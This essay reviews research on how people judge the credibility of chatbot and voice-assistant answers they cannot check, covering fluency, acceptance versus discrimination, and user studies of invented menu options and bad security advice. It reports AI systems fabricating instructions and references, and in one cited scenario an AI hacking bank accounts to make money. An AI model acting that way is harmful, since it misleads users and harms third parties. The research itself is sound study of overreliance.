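# How users judge the credibility of language-model answers they cannot check

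## Credibility, trust and answers that cannot be checked

A language model is a computer program that has learned patterns from a vast body of text and can write text in reply to a question. People use these models through chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to ask about medicines, leases, stains and tax. A search engine lists documents that a reader can open and compare, but a chat assistant often gives its own synthesis before it shows any documents, if it shows any at all. Its users therefore regularly have to decide whether to believe something they cannot check.

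Researchers have studied decisions of this kind since the 1950s as questions of *credibility*, which is how believable a person finds an answer or its source. *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (Huschens, Briesch and colleagues, 2023) reviews that work and distinguishes the credibility of the source (who is speaking), the medium (the channel) and the message (what it contains and how it is put). A source's credibility depends mostly on whether readers think it is able to make valid statements on the topic (competence) and willing to do so (trustworthiness). These perceptions can differ even when the accuracy of the content does not. In an early demonstration that Huschens and colleagues recount, Hovland and Weiss attributed the same content to a respected expert and to a disreputable source, and readers placed the two at opposite ends of the scale.

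*Trust* is an attitude, the willingness to depend on someone or something under uncertainty. In the position paper *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, Gulati and Oliver (2026) use a standard definition from organisational research, which describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability because one expects the other party to behave well. They insist on distinguishing trust from whether the system deserves it. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. *Reliance* is the behaviour of accepting an answer or acting on it. Accepting a wrong answer is *overreliance*, and rejecting a right one is *underreliance*.

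*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) uses an invented exchange to show that trust in an assistant can differ from the credibility of its answer. A user asks about a deadline and is told, "According to the agency's official notice, applications close Friday." The user has had wrong dates from the assistant before and does not trust it, but finds this answer credible because Friday is a common day for deadlines. Sending the form early does no harm, so the user relies on the answer and sends it on Thursday. A colleague who trusts the assistant far more remembers that Friday is a public holiday, finds the answer hard to believe, and plans to apply the following week. Anyone predicting their behaviour from a trust questionnaire would have been wrong about both. Whether their reliance was appropriate depends on the notice itself. If it says Monday, the first user has overrelied,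 though without harm, and if it says Friday, the colleague has underrelied and will miss the deadline.

### Four reasons why a user cannot check

An *unverifiable answer* here means one that the user cannot check before using it, even if somebody else could. Many answers go unchecked even though the user could check them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a case that Biswas and Lin cite, a federal court sanctioned attorneys who had submitted court decisions made up by an AI system. As lawyers, they knew how to look up a decision and could have checked these before submitting them.

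Users often cannot check an answer because it comes without a source. In the deadline example, the user sees a mention of an official notice but neither the notice nor a link to it. Biswas and Lin call such wording a "verification signifier", meaning language that suggests authority without showing the evidence. In the real conversations they collected, it was far more common than web addresses. A user who knows the agency's website can still look there, but someone who asks what life was like in a grandmother's village in the 1930s, and gets three vivid paragraphs with no source, may have nowhere to look.

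Other users have the source but lack the expertise to evaluate it. A parent might ask whether a child can take two medicines together, and the assistant might say yes and link to a pharmacology paper. A pharmacist could probably settle the question in a minute, but the parent can open the paper and still be unable to tell whether it supports the answer, whether the doses are comparable, or whether later research has overturned it.

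Whether users check an answer also depends on the effort involved. A tenant who pastes a ninety-page lease into the chat window and asks whether it allows subletting could read the lease, but asked the question to avoid doing so. Biswas and Lin draw on research that treats the search for evidence as a choice, in which people weigh the value of a check against the time and effort it takes. A tenant with a subletter waiting will weigh these differently from one who is just curious. In the conversations they studied, users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of their replies to something checkable.

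Users can test some answers only by acting on them. If someone spills red wine on a wool jumper and the assistant recommends white vinegar and cold water, they cannot tell from the answer whether the jumper will survive the treatment. By the time they see the result, any good or harm is done. Even the result may not show whether the advice was good. Someone who follows a suggested script in a salary negotiation and gets a small raise never finds out what raise they would have got with another script.

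The obstacles overlap, and they depend more on the person and their situation than on the answer itself. Training in the subject removes some of them, but it does not always make checking easy. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics from specialists who already had the solutions. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring fields considerably longer. The team doubts that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, which could search the web and run its own code, solved 49 of the 50.

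The team had at first counted several more of the model's answers as wrong. When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions, and in each case the model's answer proved right once the specialist corrected the solution. Chandra and colleagues had nearly ideal conditions for checking, since each problem had a definite answer and they had a worked solution to compare with the model's. They still misjudged these answers until the disagreements led them to recheck the solutions. If a specialist and the model had made the same mistake, their answers would have agreed and nobody would have had a reason to look. Ordinary users of the same model don't have a worked solution to check its answers against.

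### Vigilance and the ease of reading

Readers who cannot test an answer directly can still judge it by its *cues*, the visible features, such as length, tone or a citation, that they take as signs of its quality. Relying on cues is not in itself careless. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people could not safely depend on one another for information as heavily as they do without some means of screening what they hear. They call the mental mechanisms that do this screening *epistemic vigilance*, and they consider it compatible with trust, though not with blind trust. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians can trust each other not to collide because everyone pays a little attention to everyone else, mostly without noticing.

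Listeners screen both the speaker, for competence and good intentions, and the claim, for whether it is believable given what they already know. When they cannot check an answer, they have little background knowledge to judge the claim against, so they rely more on their judgment of the speaker. That judgment is hard to make well, because competence varies with the topic and goodwill with the circumstances. In an example from Sperber and colleagues, one may trust Joan on Japanese prints in general, but less so when she is selling one. Because such adjustments take effort, people commonly rely on a general impression, which they form quickly. The article describes a study by Willis and Todorov in which people who saw a face for a tenth of a second rated its trustworthiness much as people with unlimited time did (the correlation was 0.73).

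This kind of screening is hard to apply to a chat assistant. It has no face, and it writes about Japanese prints, tax law and first aid in much the same style, so the style gives users little indication of which subjects it handles poorly. Its goodwill is no easier to assess. Gulati and Oliver suggest that users think of a chatbot as a skilled salesperson whose objectives the deploying company has set, and they argue that fluent, responsive and friendly text produces trust without any demonstrated competence. They draw on the psychological literature rather than an experiment of their own, but they identify the cues that remain when the usual ones are missing.

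Researchers disagree about how strongly people lean towards belief. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues told participants that they were learning words of the Hopi language, showed them sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", and followed each with the signal TRUE or FALSE. Participants who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false sentences as true, which suggested that people believe first and correct afterwards. Sperber and colleagues object that participants had no reason to be on guard, because it made no difference to them whether a sentence about a Monishna was false. When Hasson and colleagues repeated the procedure with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic belief disappeared. If that is right, people screen what they read when they have something at stake, and the important question is what their screening detects.

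When users judge an answer they cannot check, they may be responding largely to how easy it is to read. *Fluency* is how smoothly a text reads, and *processing fluency* is the ease the reader feels in taking it in. Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, lists five things people consider when they judge a claim: whether it fits with what they know, whether it is coherent, whether evidence supports it, whether others accept it, and whether its source is credible. People can assess each of these in detail, or they can rely on the feeling of ease for all five, because familiar, coherent and congenial material is easier to process. But people notice the ease and not its cause. In one of the studies Schwarz describes, readers expected an exercise routine to be harder to do when the instructions were in a font that was harder to read.

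In the classic experiment on legibility and judgments of truth, Reber and Schwarz (1999), *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, asked 229 undergraduates to judge 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B", such as "Osorno is in Chile". Half named well-known cities and half obscure ones. The statements appeared on a white screen, some in blue or red, which stood out clearly, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which stood out less. Participants judged the clearly visible statements true significantly more often than chance, and the less visible ones true at chance level. According to the summary of the experiment in Antes, Schwan and Huff (2025), *Processing of veracity cues*, this happened whether or not the statements were true, so legibility made participants answer "true" more often without making them more accurate.

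In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online studies with high- and low-contrast text. They also varied whether an easy statement came as a surprise after a run of hard ones, a condition in which earlier work had found an effect on truth judgments. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, which suggests the contrast made reading easier, but they did not judge them true more often. When Aktepe and Heck pooled their results with the published ones, the effect of text colour on truth judgments looked less robust than psychologists had thought.

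Repetition also makes a statement easier to process, and the evidence on its effect is much more extensive. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found that people rate a statement as truer when they encounter it again. After correction for small-study bias, the difference was 0.37 standard deviations, a small effect that varied considerably between studies. Ease of processing is only one explanation, since people may also remember having encountered the statement and take that as confirmation. None of these experiments used a chatbot's prose, and it would take experiments on the style of model answers to establish whether its polish has the same effect.

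Is it a mistake to go by ease? Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, argue that often it is not. They consider statements that a person has met before, and apply Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) / [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

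Reber and Unkelbach then assume that repetition makes true and false statements equally fluent. The two fluency terms cancel, leaving P(true), the share of true statements among those the person has met. If most of those statements are true, believing the fluent ones is more accurate than guessing. They give two reasons to expect most to be true. Speakers mostly say what they believe, and each true figure has countless false alternatives, none of which is likely to come up as often.

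The same algebra also shows a weakness in the strategy. They assume that a fluent statement is no likelier to be true than any other statement the person has met, so the strategy's success depends entirely on how many of those statements are true, and fluency adds nothing. They illustrate with a person who judges 60% of fluent statements true, regardless of their truth, in a world where 90% are true. Of 100 statements, this person correctly accepts 54 and correctly rejects 4, so is right 58 times. The 60% is close to what Unkelbach and Stahl had observed in 71 students, who judged difficult statements true 58.7% of the time if they had met them half an hour before. The same reasoning applies to a language model whose right and wrong answers read equally smoothly, so judging its answers by smoothness works only as well as the model is accurate.

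### Acceptance and discrimination

The *acceptance rate* is the share of answers that users judge correct. *Discrimination* is the acceptance rate for right answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones. In Reber and Unkelbach's illustration, a person accepts 60% of true statements and 60% of false ones, so discrimination is zero.

Now take a user who does slightly better, accepting 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. Discrimination is 10 percentage points. How often this user ends up with a wrong answer depends heavily on the model:

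| Out of 100 answers | 80 are right | 95 are right |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 72 | 85.5 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 16 | 4 |
| All answers accepted | 88 | 89.5 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | about 18% | about 4.5% |
| Right answers rejected | 8 | 9.5 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 4 | 1 |

With the better model, the share of wrong answers among those accepted falls by three quarters, even though the user judges exactly as before. Psychologists often make half of their test statements false. Under those conditions, the same user would accept 85 answers in 100, of which 40, or 47%, would be wrong. The error share from such an experiment is therefore a poor guide to daily life unless one also knows how many of the answers were right.

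The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Suppose the weaker model, with 80 right answers in 100, starts to write more smoothly, and the user then accepts 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. Acceptance rises from 88 answers to 94, which a company might report as growing confidence in its product, but discrimination halves. Now suppose instead that a warning sign leads the user to accept only 40% of wrong answers and still 90% of right ones. Acceptance falls to 80, and the share of wrong answers among those accepted drops from 18% to 10%. A study that reports only how much people trusted or accepted the answers would not show that the user got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in the first case and better in the second.

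As models improve, a weak ability to tell right answers from wrong ones becomes harder to notice and, by one measure, less useful. With the better model in the table, the user rejects 9.5 right answers for each wrong one caught. Someone who accepted every answer would decide correctly 95 times in 100, compared with 86.5 for this user. That comparison treats every mistake as equally bad, which is reasonable for a film recommendation but not for a dose of medicine, where catching one wrong answer may justify doubting many right ones.

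Experience with a good model may also make users less doubtful. In a study by Unkelbach that Reber and Unkelbach report, participants first saw statements that they knew to be true or false. When they then judged statements of unknown truth, they favoured legible ones if the legible statements had all been true before, and less legible ones if the legible statements had all been false. People learn from experience whether easy reading goes with truth, so a user who has read hundreds of smooth and correct answers has learned to accept the next one.

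The remaining errors may also be harder to see. In the physics problems of Chandra and colleagues, the weaker models made some mistakes that would have been obvious to an expert, such as using formulas for five dimensions in a four-dimensional problem. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 of the 50 problems, and its errors were subtle. This is one benchmark in one field, but if the pattern is general, users' discrimination between right and wrong answers could shrink as accuracy grows, and they would get little sign of it. If 95 of 100 answers were right, and a user who could no longer tell right from wrong accepted 90% of both, 5% of the accepted answers would be wrong, compared with 4.5% before.

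## Software help that named a menu option that did not exist

People who follow software instructions find out fairly soon whether the steps work, so software help is a good setting for studying how failure affects credibility. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024) observed 16 people who attempted PowerPoint and Excel tasks with the help of two assistants. Nobody finished a task, yet 12 people called one assistant's PowerPoint help accurate, and eight said the same of the other's.

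None of the 16 participants was an expert in machine learning. Ten knew ChatGPT, though none had used it for tasks like these, and seven used PowerPoint and Excel often. Each did two tasks with each assistant, thinking aloud and sharing their screen over a video call. One task was to build an animated project timeline in PowerPoint, and another was to use linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, to predict sales from income in Excel. Participants filled in a questionnaire after each task, and the researchers interviewed them at the end.

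Both assistants ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. One was a plain imitation of ChatGPT. The researchers built the other, SoftAIBot, to look up relevant passages in the software's documentation before answering. It also suggested improvements to the user's prompt, but most participants ignored them. The researchers compared every answer with a solution they had worked out in advance, and scored its accuracy and its relevance to the request. They also scored how much of each task the participants had completed.

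| Average score | PowerPoint, plain | PowerPoint, SoftAIBot | Excel, plain | Excel, SoftAIBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the help | 37.5% | 64.4% | 45% | 65.7% |
| Relevance of the help | 44.4% | 74.7% | 55.4% | 78.2% |
| Share of the task completed | 35% | 45% | 40% | 55% |

The documentation clearly improved the help, but the gains in completion were smaller and not statistically significant, and people often completed steps incorrectly. The raters had built SoftAIBot, which warrants some caution about the size of its lead. GPT-4 is also long out of date, so how people responded to the errors is of more lasting interest than the error rates.

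### The zigzag path

Participant P15 wanted a shape to move down the slide and back up, and asked the plain assistant how to animate it "almost like a zigzag". The reply gave six numbered steps. The first four were to open the presentation, insert a shape, go to the Animations tab and open a list named More Motion Paths. The fifth was to scroll down, select the zigzag option and click OK, and the sixth explained how to adjust the path.

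According to Khurana and colleagues, the application had no zigzag option. P15 could not find it and wondered why "all the burden" of finding it had fallen on a beginner, but did not conclude that the assistant had made it up. When asked about the assistants more generally, P15 said, "I [will] doubt myself before doubting AI."

The invented step was hard to spot because it closely resembled a real one. Five of the six steps were ordinary PowerPoint directions, and a list of motion paths is where one would expect to find a zigzag. P15 could have detected the error only by opening the list. Because menus differ between versions of a program, even a user who looks for an option and doesn't find it cannot easily tell whether the model invented it or it exists in another version. Six of the 16 participants suspected that the assistants were describing a different version from theirs.

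### A reply that matches the question

According to Khurana and colleagues, people believed the assistants because they always got a reply, the reply matched the question, and it came as tidy steps in plain English. None of these features has much to do with whether the content was right.

Thirteen of the 16 participants found both assistants relevant, unlike Siri and Google, which they said do not always have a response. *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (2023) measured people's trust after several kinds of failure, including silence. P12 complained that Siri kept offering options unrelated to the request, whereas with the new assistants "what you put that's what you're getting". P12 trusted the output because it matched the request, by P12's estimate, 90 to 95% of the time, and so treated relevance as a measure of whether the help was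 right. The estimate was also generous, since the researchers' own relevance scores averaged between 44% and 78%.

P15 took any reply at all as a sign of competence, remarking that the assistant still worked when given "gibberish". Fourteen of the 16 participants assumed that SoftAIBot was correct because its response was well formatted, and P14 liked getting "baby steps".

These inferences work fairly well with a search engine. If someone searches for a zigzag animation and finds a page describing one, the option probably exists, because whoever wrote the page did not know the query. A language model, however, generates its reply from the prompt, and P15's prompt contained the word "zigzag". The reply would have matched the prompt just as closely whether or not PowerPoint had such an option, so the match was no evidence either way. Many participants had not adjusted for this difference.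 Ten of the 16 began with prompts phrased like search queries, and P15 said that the assistant worked "same as a search engine".

The account is based on what people said in interviews. The experiment did not vary relevance while holding accuracy constant, so it cannot show how much relevance alone adds to a reply's credibility. However, people gave the same reasons in more recent studies with other tasks and newer models.

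In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) gave 20 people with no training in data visualisation three tasks each to do with ChatGPT, such as using a film dataset to show an investor which genres perform better. Seven treated ChatGPT's ability to follow their prompts as evidence that it was trustworthy. One of them, P5, gave it the top trust rating because it produced "almost exactly what I wanted". Eight pointed to how clear the charts looked. P4 called a chart "very understandable", although P4's charts had an average of 2.4 design flaws each.

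In 26 of the 60 sessions, a chart was of little or no use, the participant wrote down a false conclusion, or both. ChatGPT was not especially good even at what people praised it for, and in 12 sessions it left out part of the request. P3, for example, asked how fuel efficiency had changed across car models and regions and got a chart of regions only. Two other participants got nearly identical line charts of film budgets and takings that showed opposite trends, because ChatGPT had averaged the figures for one and added them up for the other. Each chart answered the question, but neither participant could have seen from it that the other calculation would reverse the trend. Lee and colleagues counted three attempts to verify the data across the 60 sessions.

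People can also prefer usable advice to better-supported advice when they see the two side by side. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed crowd workers pairs of answers to the same question and asked which they trusted more. One answer drew on passages that covered the question well, and the other on partly relevant passages or on the model's memory alone. The workers chose the better-supported answer in 84 of 300 comparisons; in the rest they preferred the weaker one or neither. In their comments, they often favoured the weaker answer for being clearer or easier to act on, and one worker praised an answer for its "practical, named resources". When the researchers added notes explaining the weaker answer's shortcomings, workers chose the better-supported answer in 165 comparisons.

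The weaker answers here were less detailed or unsourced but not necessarily false, so preferring one was not always a mistake. The sample was also small, with only 21 participants, six of whom supplied 180 of the 300 judgments. Still, a zigzag option is the kind of practical, named resource that these readers liked.

### Why users blamed themselves

In a study by Khurana and colleagues, ten of the 16 participants were given invented instructions that they could not match to anything in the program. The researchers report that these participants felt they had to make the instructions work and came away with a mistaken idea of the program's menus. When a step failed, one participant, P05, could not tell whether the fault lay in the prompt, the computer or the solution. Another thought the assistant was probably "giving me correct step" and that someone who used Excel more regularly would have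 known how to apply it.

A beginner has good reason to suspect a beginner's error, and how good depends on how often the assistant is right. Suppose that wrong instructions always fail, and that a novice also bungles half of the right ones. Then the chance that a failed instruction was wrong is

P(wrong | failed) = P(wrong) / [P(wrong) + P(right) × 0.5]

If 80% of instructions are right, the assistant is at fault in one third of failures, and a user who accepts the blame will usually be correct. If only 40% are right, the assistant's share rises to three quarters, and accepting the blame is usually a mistake. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that P15 mostly misjudged the assistant. Someone who thinks "Because it is AI, how can it be wrong?", as P15 put it, assumes that wrong instructions almost never happen, and so won't count any failure against the assistant. By the same formula,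 a better model that is right 95% of the time would be at fault in only about one failure in ten. Its users would usually be right to blame themselves, which would make the remaining wrong instructions harder to recognise even after they have failed.

In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), people who considered scenarios in which an AI behaved badly often held the human in the scenario partly responsible as well. The more experienced users among them frequently blamed poor prompting, and one said that the person "did not give clear parameters".

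This changes when the AI's contribution is obvious. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 people read about a user who asked an AI to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They gave the AI an average blame score of 78.4 and the user 45. These readers knew who had chosen the harmful step, whereas P15 knew only that something was missing from a menu.

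### What the ratings can and cannot establish

Khurana and colleagues conclude that users could not recognise the difference in accuracy between the two assistants. For PowerPoint, 12 of 16 users judged SoftAIBot's help accurate and eight judged the plain assistant's help accurate, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.55). With only 16 people, this is weak support for their conclusion.

The same people judged both assistants, so only those who called one accurate and not the other help to compare the two. The gap of four is the strongest evidence of a difference if exactly four people did so, all in favour of SoftAIBot. Even then, chance alone would put all four on the same side one time in eight, and researchers usually ask for one in twenty. With totals of 12 and eight, no pattern of individual answers could have given a statistically significant result. The study is compatible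 with users having noticed nothing or a good deal.

Participants did differ in how much they trusted the two assistants. For the PowerPoint tasks, 14 of the 16 trusted SoftAIBot and four trusted the plain assistant, a difference that Khurana and colleagues report as significant (p = 0.006). They used a test meant for answers from separate groups, although the same people judged both assistants, but the difference is large enough to remain significant in a paired test. Even if the answers paired up in the least favourable way, with 12 people trusting only SoftAIBot and two only the plain assistant, chance would produce such a lopsided split only about one time in 77. (The researchers also write, beside their chart of the answers, that a majority trusted both assistants, which is hard to reconcile with a count of four.) For Excel, they found no significant difference in trust, although SoftAIBot's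 help was about 20 points more accurate there too.

Nine of the 16 participants also came to doubt the plain assistant, whose answers they found generic and hard to apply. Khurana and colleagues use the phrase "blind faith" in a heading, which fits P15 well enough but is too strong for the group as a whole.

It is harder to tell what the PowerPoint users were responding to, because SoftAIBot's help was more accurate, more specific and more fully laid out. People also filled in the questionnaire after trying to follow the help, so their ratings mix first impressions with what happened when they tried it. P14, for example, trusted SoftAIBot partly because P14 "could find all the steps" it mentioned, which is a real but limited test of the directions.

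### Checking by doing

Only three of the 16 participants recognised that a language model does not always give facts. They compared the assistants with Google and with Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, and considered both more credible. P07 said a Stack Overflow answer is visibly one person's comment, and there are ways to judge how far to trust it. P07 wanted to assess a solution before spending time on it, but with the assistants had "no way to verify that at first sight" and would have to follow the steps to see whether they worked.

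Users could check the instructions only by carrying them out. Looking for a menu option takes a minute or two, and the result is fairly clear. The result is less clear for a regression in Excel, where the program may accept every step and still return a number that the user cannot judge.

Making answers easier to check may help. *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (Khurana, Su and colleagues, 2025) had 20 people use two assistants. One tried to do the whole task, while the other gave step-by-step guidance with pictures of the buttons and menu items, and automated only the trivial parts. In Google Sheets, people completed 88.5% of their tasks with the guided assistant and 35% with the automatic one. In Figma, a design program that none of them had used, they completed 55% and 20%. One participant described matching "those little pictures" with the icons on the screen. If P15's assistant had been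 required to show a picture of the zigzag option, it presumably could not have done so, because the option did not exist.

However, the comparison is biased in favour of the pictures, because the two assistants differed in several ways and the automatic one often did the wrong thing, such as colouring an entire spreadsheet when the user wanted only certain values coloured. The researchers did not test the pictures separately.

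Checks of this kind can also mislead, because a user can confirm that the directions are right without learning whether the advice is sound. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, asked 15 people who were not security professionals to set up a work laptop with a chatbot's help. The participants worked on a real Windows system and had no internet access. The chatbot gave sound advice for the first three of five tasks and bad advice for the last two, such as choosing a password of three or four characters or running several antivirus programs at once. Its directions through the Windows menus stayed mostly correct during the last two tasks. Eight people followed all of the bad advice and four followed some of it. Participants completed 16 of the 30 badly advised tasks as the chatbot recommended.

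Correct directions made the chatbot more believable even to people who rejected its advice. It told P12 to disable the automatic screen lock. P12 said this was wrong but raised the trust rating from two to three out of five, apparently because the chatbot had correctly described where to find the setting. P9 received bad firewall advice with correct directions, but tried to follow them in the wrong program, found that nothing matched, and stopped trusting the chatbot altogether. P9 was right to distrust the chatbot, but did so because of this mix-up rather than because the advice was bad.

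Lit and colleagues found that the supposedly good chatbot also invented advice, and its users did not question it. Wrong directions, however, lowered trust when people could see on the screen that they were wrong. The zigzag option was a wrong direction of this kind, so it is among the errors a user is most likely to catch.

By the researchers' classification, participants trusted the chatbot in 34 of 42 ratings when its advice was good but in only 11 of 28 when it was bad. Their behaviour changed less than their attitude. P2 had no experience with firewalls and so followed the firewall instructions with "little confidence in their correctness". P11, who disliked chatbots and said that an average person should not rely on one for this, still opened the network ports it suggested. Part of this is surely due to the experiment, since the task sheets told people to act on the chatbot's advice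 and they had nowhere else to look. But a new employee with a company chatbot and a deadline may be in much the same position.

People can lose confidence in a model's help as they use it longer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 laboratory beginners to work for eight weeks with the internet alone or with the internet and the leading models of mid-2025. Very few people in either group finished the main sequence of tasks, and the completion rates did not differ significantly. Between the second week and the eighth, the people with the models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while those without became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource, which fits a complaint in the PowerPoint study from P11, who wanted screenshots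 showing where things were.

The beginners in the laboratory trial had weeks of practical results to learn from, although Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may still lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer. The trial did not measure whether the beginners got better at telling right answers from wrong ones as their doubts grew.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that people need to find out whether a model's answers were right in order to judge its credibility. Participants answered two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for one of the options. An earlier group had got only 47% of the questions right, slightly below chance. The model always argued for the right answer with some participants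 and always for the wrong answer with others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on the model that was always right 67% of the time and on the one that was always wrong 21% of the time. When they did not learn it, the model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

Reliance began high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. People could tell little from the arguments about whether the model was right. A model that argued for the truth had an advantage only when participants were already very confident in their own answer.

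Jones and colleagues gave unambiguous feedback, which named the correct option and left nobody else to blame. P15's feedback was a menu with no zigzag option, which did not show the right instruction or whose mistake it was.

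## Voice assistants that fail to answer

Older versions of voice assistants such as Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant match each spoken request to one of a fixed set of actions. When they find no match, they usually say so or do nothing, so the user knows at once that something went wrong. By contrast, the chatbot in the PowerPoint study invented a menu option that looked like any other.

For *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures*, Amanda Baughan and colleagues asked 107 people to describe times when a voice assistant had failed them. They sorted the 199 failures into 12 kinds and interviewed 12 other users at length. They then surveyed 268 people, who read one failure of each kind and imagined it happening with an assistant they had used before. After each one, respondents rated from 0 to 100 their confidence in the assistant's ability to respond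 accurately to commands, its benevolence (whether it is designed to satisfy those commands) and its integrity (whether it will avoid harming its users).

| Kind of failure | An example from the collection | Ability | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible misreading of an ambiguous request | Asked the age of the fighter Johnny Walker, it gave the founding year of the whisky company | 62.6 | 67.9 |
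| Switching on uninvited | It replied to "Can you share your screen?", which the user had said to a colleague | 57.9 | 64.2 |
| Responding too late | A driver had to ask again for the route to a national park | 49.3 | 55.6 |
| Losing the request in noise | It could not make out a question about the weather over children and a dog | 49.2 | 57.9 |
| Cutting the user off | Asked to multiply four numbers, it multiplied three | 48.7 | 58.1 |
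| "I don't understand" | It did not recognise "wake up the twins", a routine that had worked before | 45.3 | 52.5 |
| Wrong answer | It gave 1am as a restaurant's closing time, but the restaurant closed at 11:30pm | 44.0 | 54.3 |
| No action | It listened to a question about a film's release date, then switched off | 43.2 | 50.7 |
| Misunderstanding | Asked for the theme from *Halloween*, it played scary sounds | 42.4 | 52.9 |
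| Mishearing | It gave the temperature in Marietta, Georgia, instead of Murrieta, California | 42.3 | 51.0 |
| Not waking up | It ignored a request for a ten-minute timer | 41.2 | 47.1 |
| Endless listening | It went on listening until the user got up and turned off the lights | 38.5 | 47.0 |

Respondents kept the most confidence after a plausible misreading. Baughan and colleagues report that users tended to blame themselves for these failures, much as P15 did over the missing zigzag. The researchers think the failures at the bottom of the table reduced confidence the most because they wasted people's time. Wasted time can explain only part of the difference, because a late response also wastes time but scored better than a wrong answer.

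Confidence in the assistant's ability was about the same after a wrong answer (44.0) as after "I don't understand" (45.3) or no action at all (43.2), and the differences were not statistically significant. But confidence in its integrity averaged 53.6 after a wrong answer, the lowest of the 12 kinds of failure, compared with 61.8 when the assistant failed to wake up. This may be because users can act on a wrong answer. In the restaurant example, the user drove there before finding out that it had closed, a trip they would not have made if the assistant had said nothing.

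The survey had no scenario in which the assistant worked, so its results rank the failures but don't show how much each one reduced confidence. Respondents also only imagined the failures. *Evaluating Trust in the Context of Conversational Information Systems* (Aribandi, Agrawal and Chakraborty, 2021) studied real ones, though with only five people. The participants, who lived in India and had little experience of digital technology, asked a voice bot about farming in Hindi. The bot came in four versions, some with a friendly greeting and a cartoon face. People liked the friendlier versions more, but they gave any version a low trust rating whenever it failed to understand them.

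### Dropping a task and coming back to it

The people Baughan and colleagues interviewed seldom gave up on their assistants after a failure. They usually stopped using the assistant for the task that had gone wrong, kept using it for others, and tried again later. One interviewee, whose assistant had confused the names of contacts, made the next few calls manually and later tried voice dialling again while walking to the car with keys in one hand. Another, whose assistant could not find a particular sweater, took over that search but kept shopping for groceries by voice.

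Easy tasks such as playing music helped to restore trust. Sometimes trust varied within a single task. One interviewee, after having to spell out the name of the band 100 gecs, still considered the assistant a very good music player but was wary of asking for certain musicians. Repeated failure could also lead users to stop experimenting. After several failed attempts to play songs in Spanish and French, one person concluded that the assistant could not understand other languages at all.

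Survey respondents made similar distinctions between tasks. After reading about the failures, they rated their trust in the assistant to play a song at 3.29 out of 5, to text a colleague at 2.34 and to transfer money at 1.56. Many might not have let a voice assistant transfer money before reading about them either.

People who adjust in this way gradually learn what an assistant is good for, if they can tell when it has failed. The same can happen with a chatbot. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (Bouyzourn and Birch, 2025), a postgraduate student called Ishaan (a pseudonym) described coming to trust ChatGPT for gathering information, then looking up its references and finding that they did not exist. Ishaan stopped trusting it for complex work but still trusted it for basic tasks such as correcting grammar. The voice assistant users learned of most failures by waiting for a response,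 whereas Ishaan had to look up the references.

### Forgiven or unnoticed

If people go on trusting a chatbot that makes mistakes, they may be forgiving the mistakes because the answers are otherwise so helpful, or they may not be noticing them. The voice assistant survey offers some indirect evidence on this question. Respondents knew from the instructions that the assistant had made a mistake. They had about as little confidence in its ability as if it had given no answer, and less confidence that it would do no harm, so they apparently gave it no credit for answering.

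This suggests that people keep trusting fluent model answers because they do not notice the errors. The survey alone cannot establish this, because nobody in it rated a language model. Users might be more lenient with a system that has just drafted a good letter for them than with one that plays songs and sets timers. A wrong closing time is also a single fact, while a chatbot's error may appear in a page of otherwise sound advice, and a user who finds it may still value the rest.

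The experiment by Jones and colleagues provides more direct support, because people relied much less on the model that was always wrong when they learned the correct answers. But it included no model that declined to answer, so it cannot show whether a known error reduces trust in a chatbot as much as a non-answer does.

### ChatGPT through Alexa

To study a voice assistant's failures in daily life, Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024), in *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, placed Alexa speakers in the homes of 15 older individuals and couples for four weeks. A recorder beside each speaker switched on when Alexa did and ran for ten seconds after each exchange, so it also picked up what people muttered afterwards.

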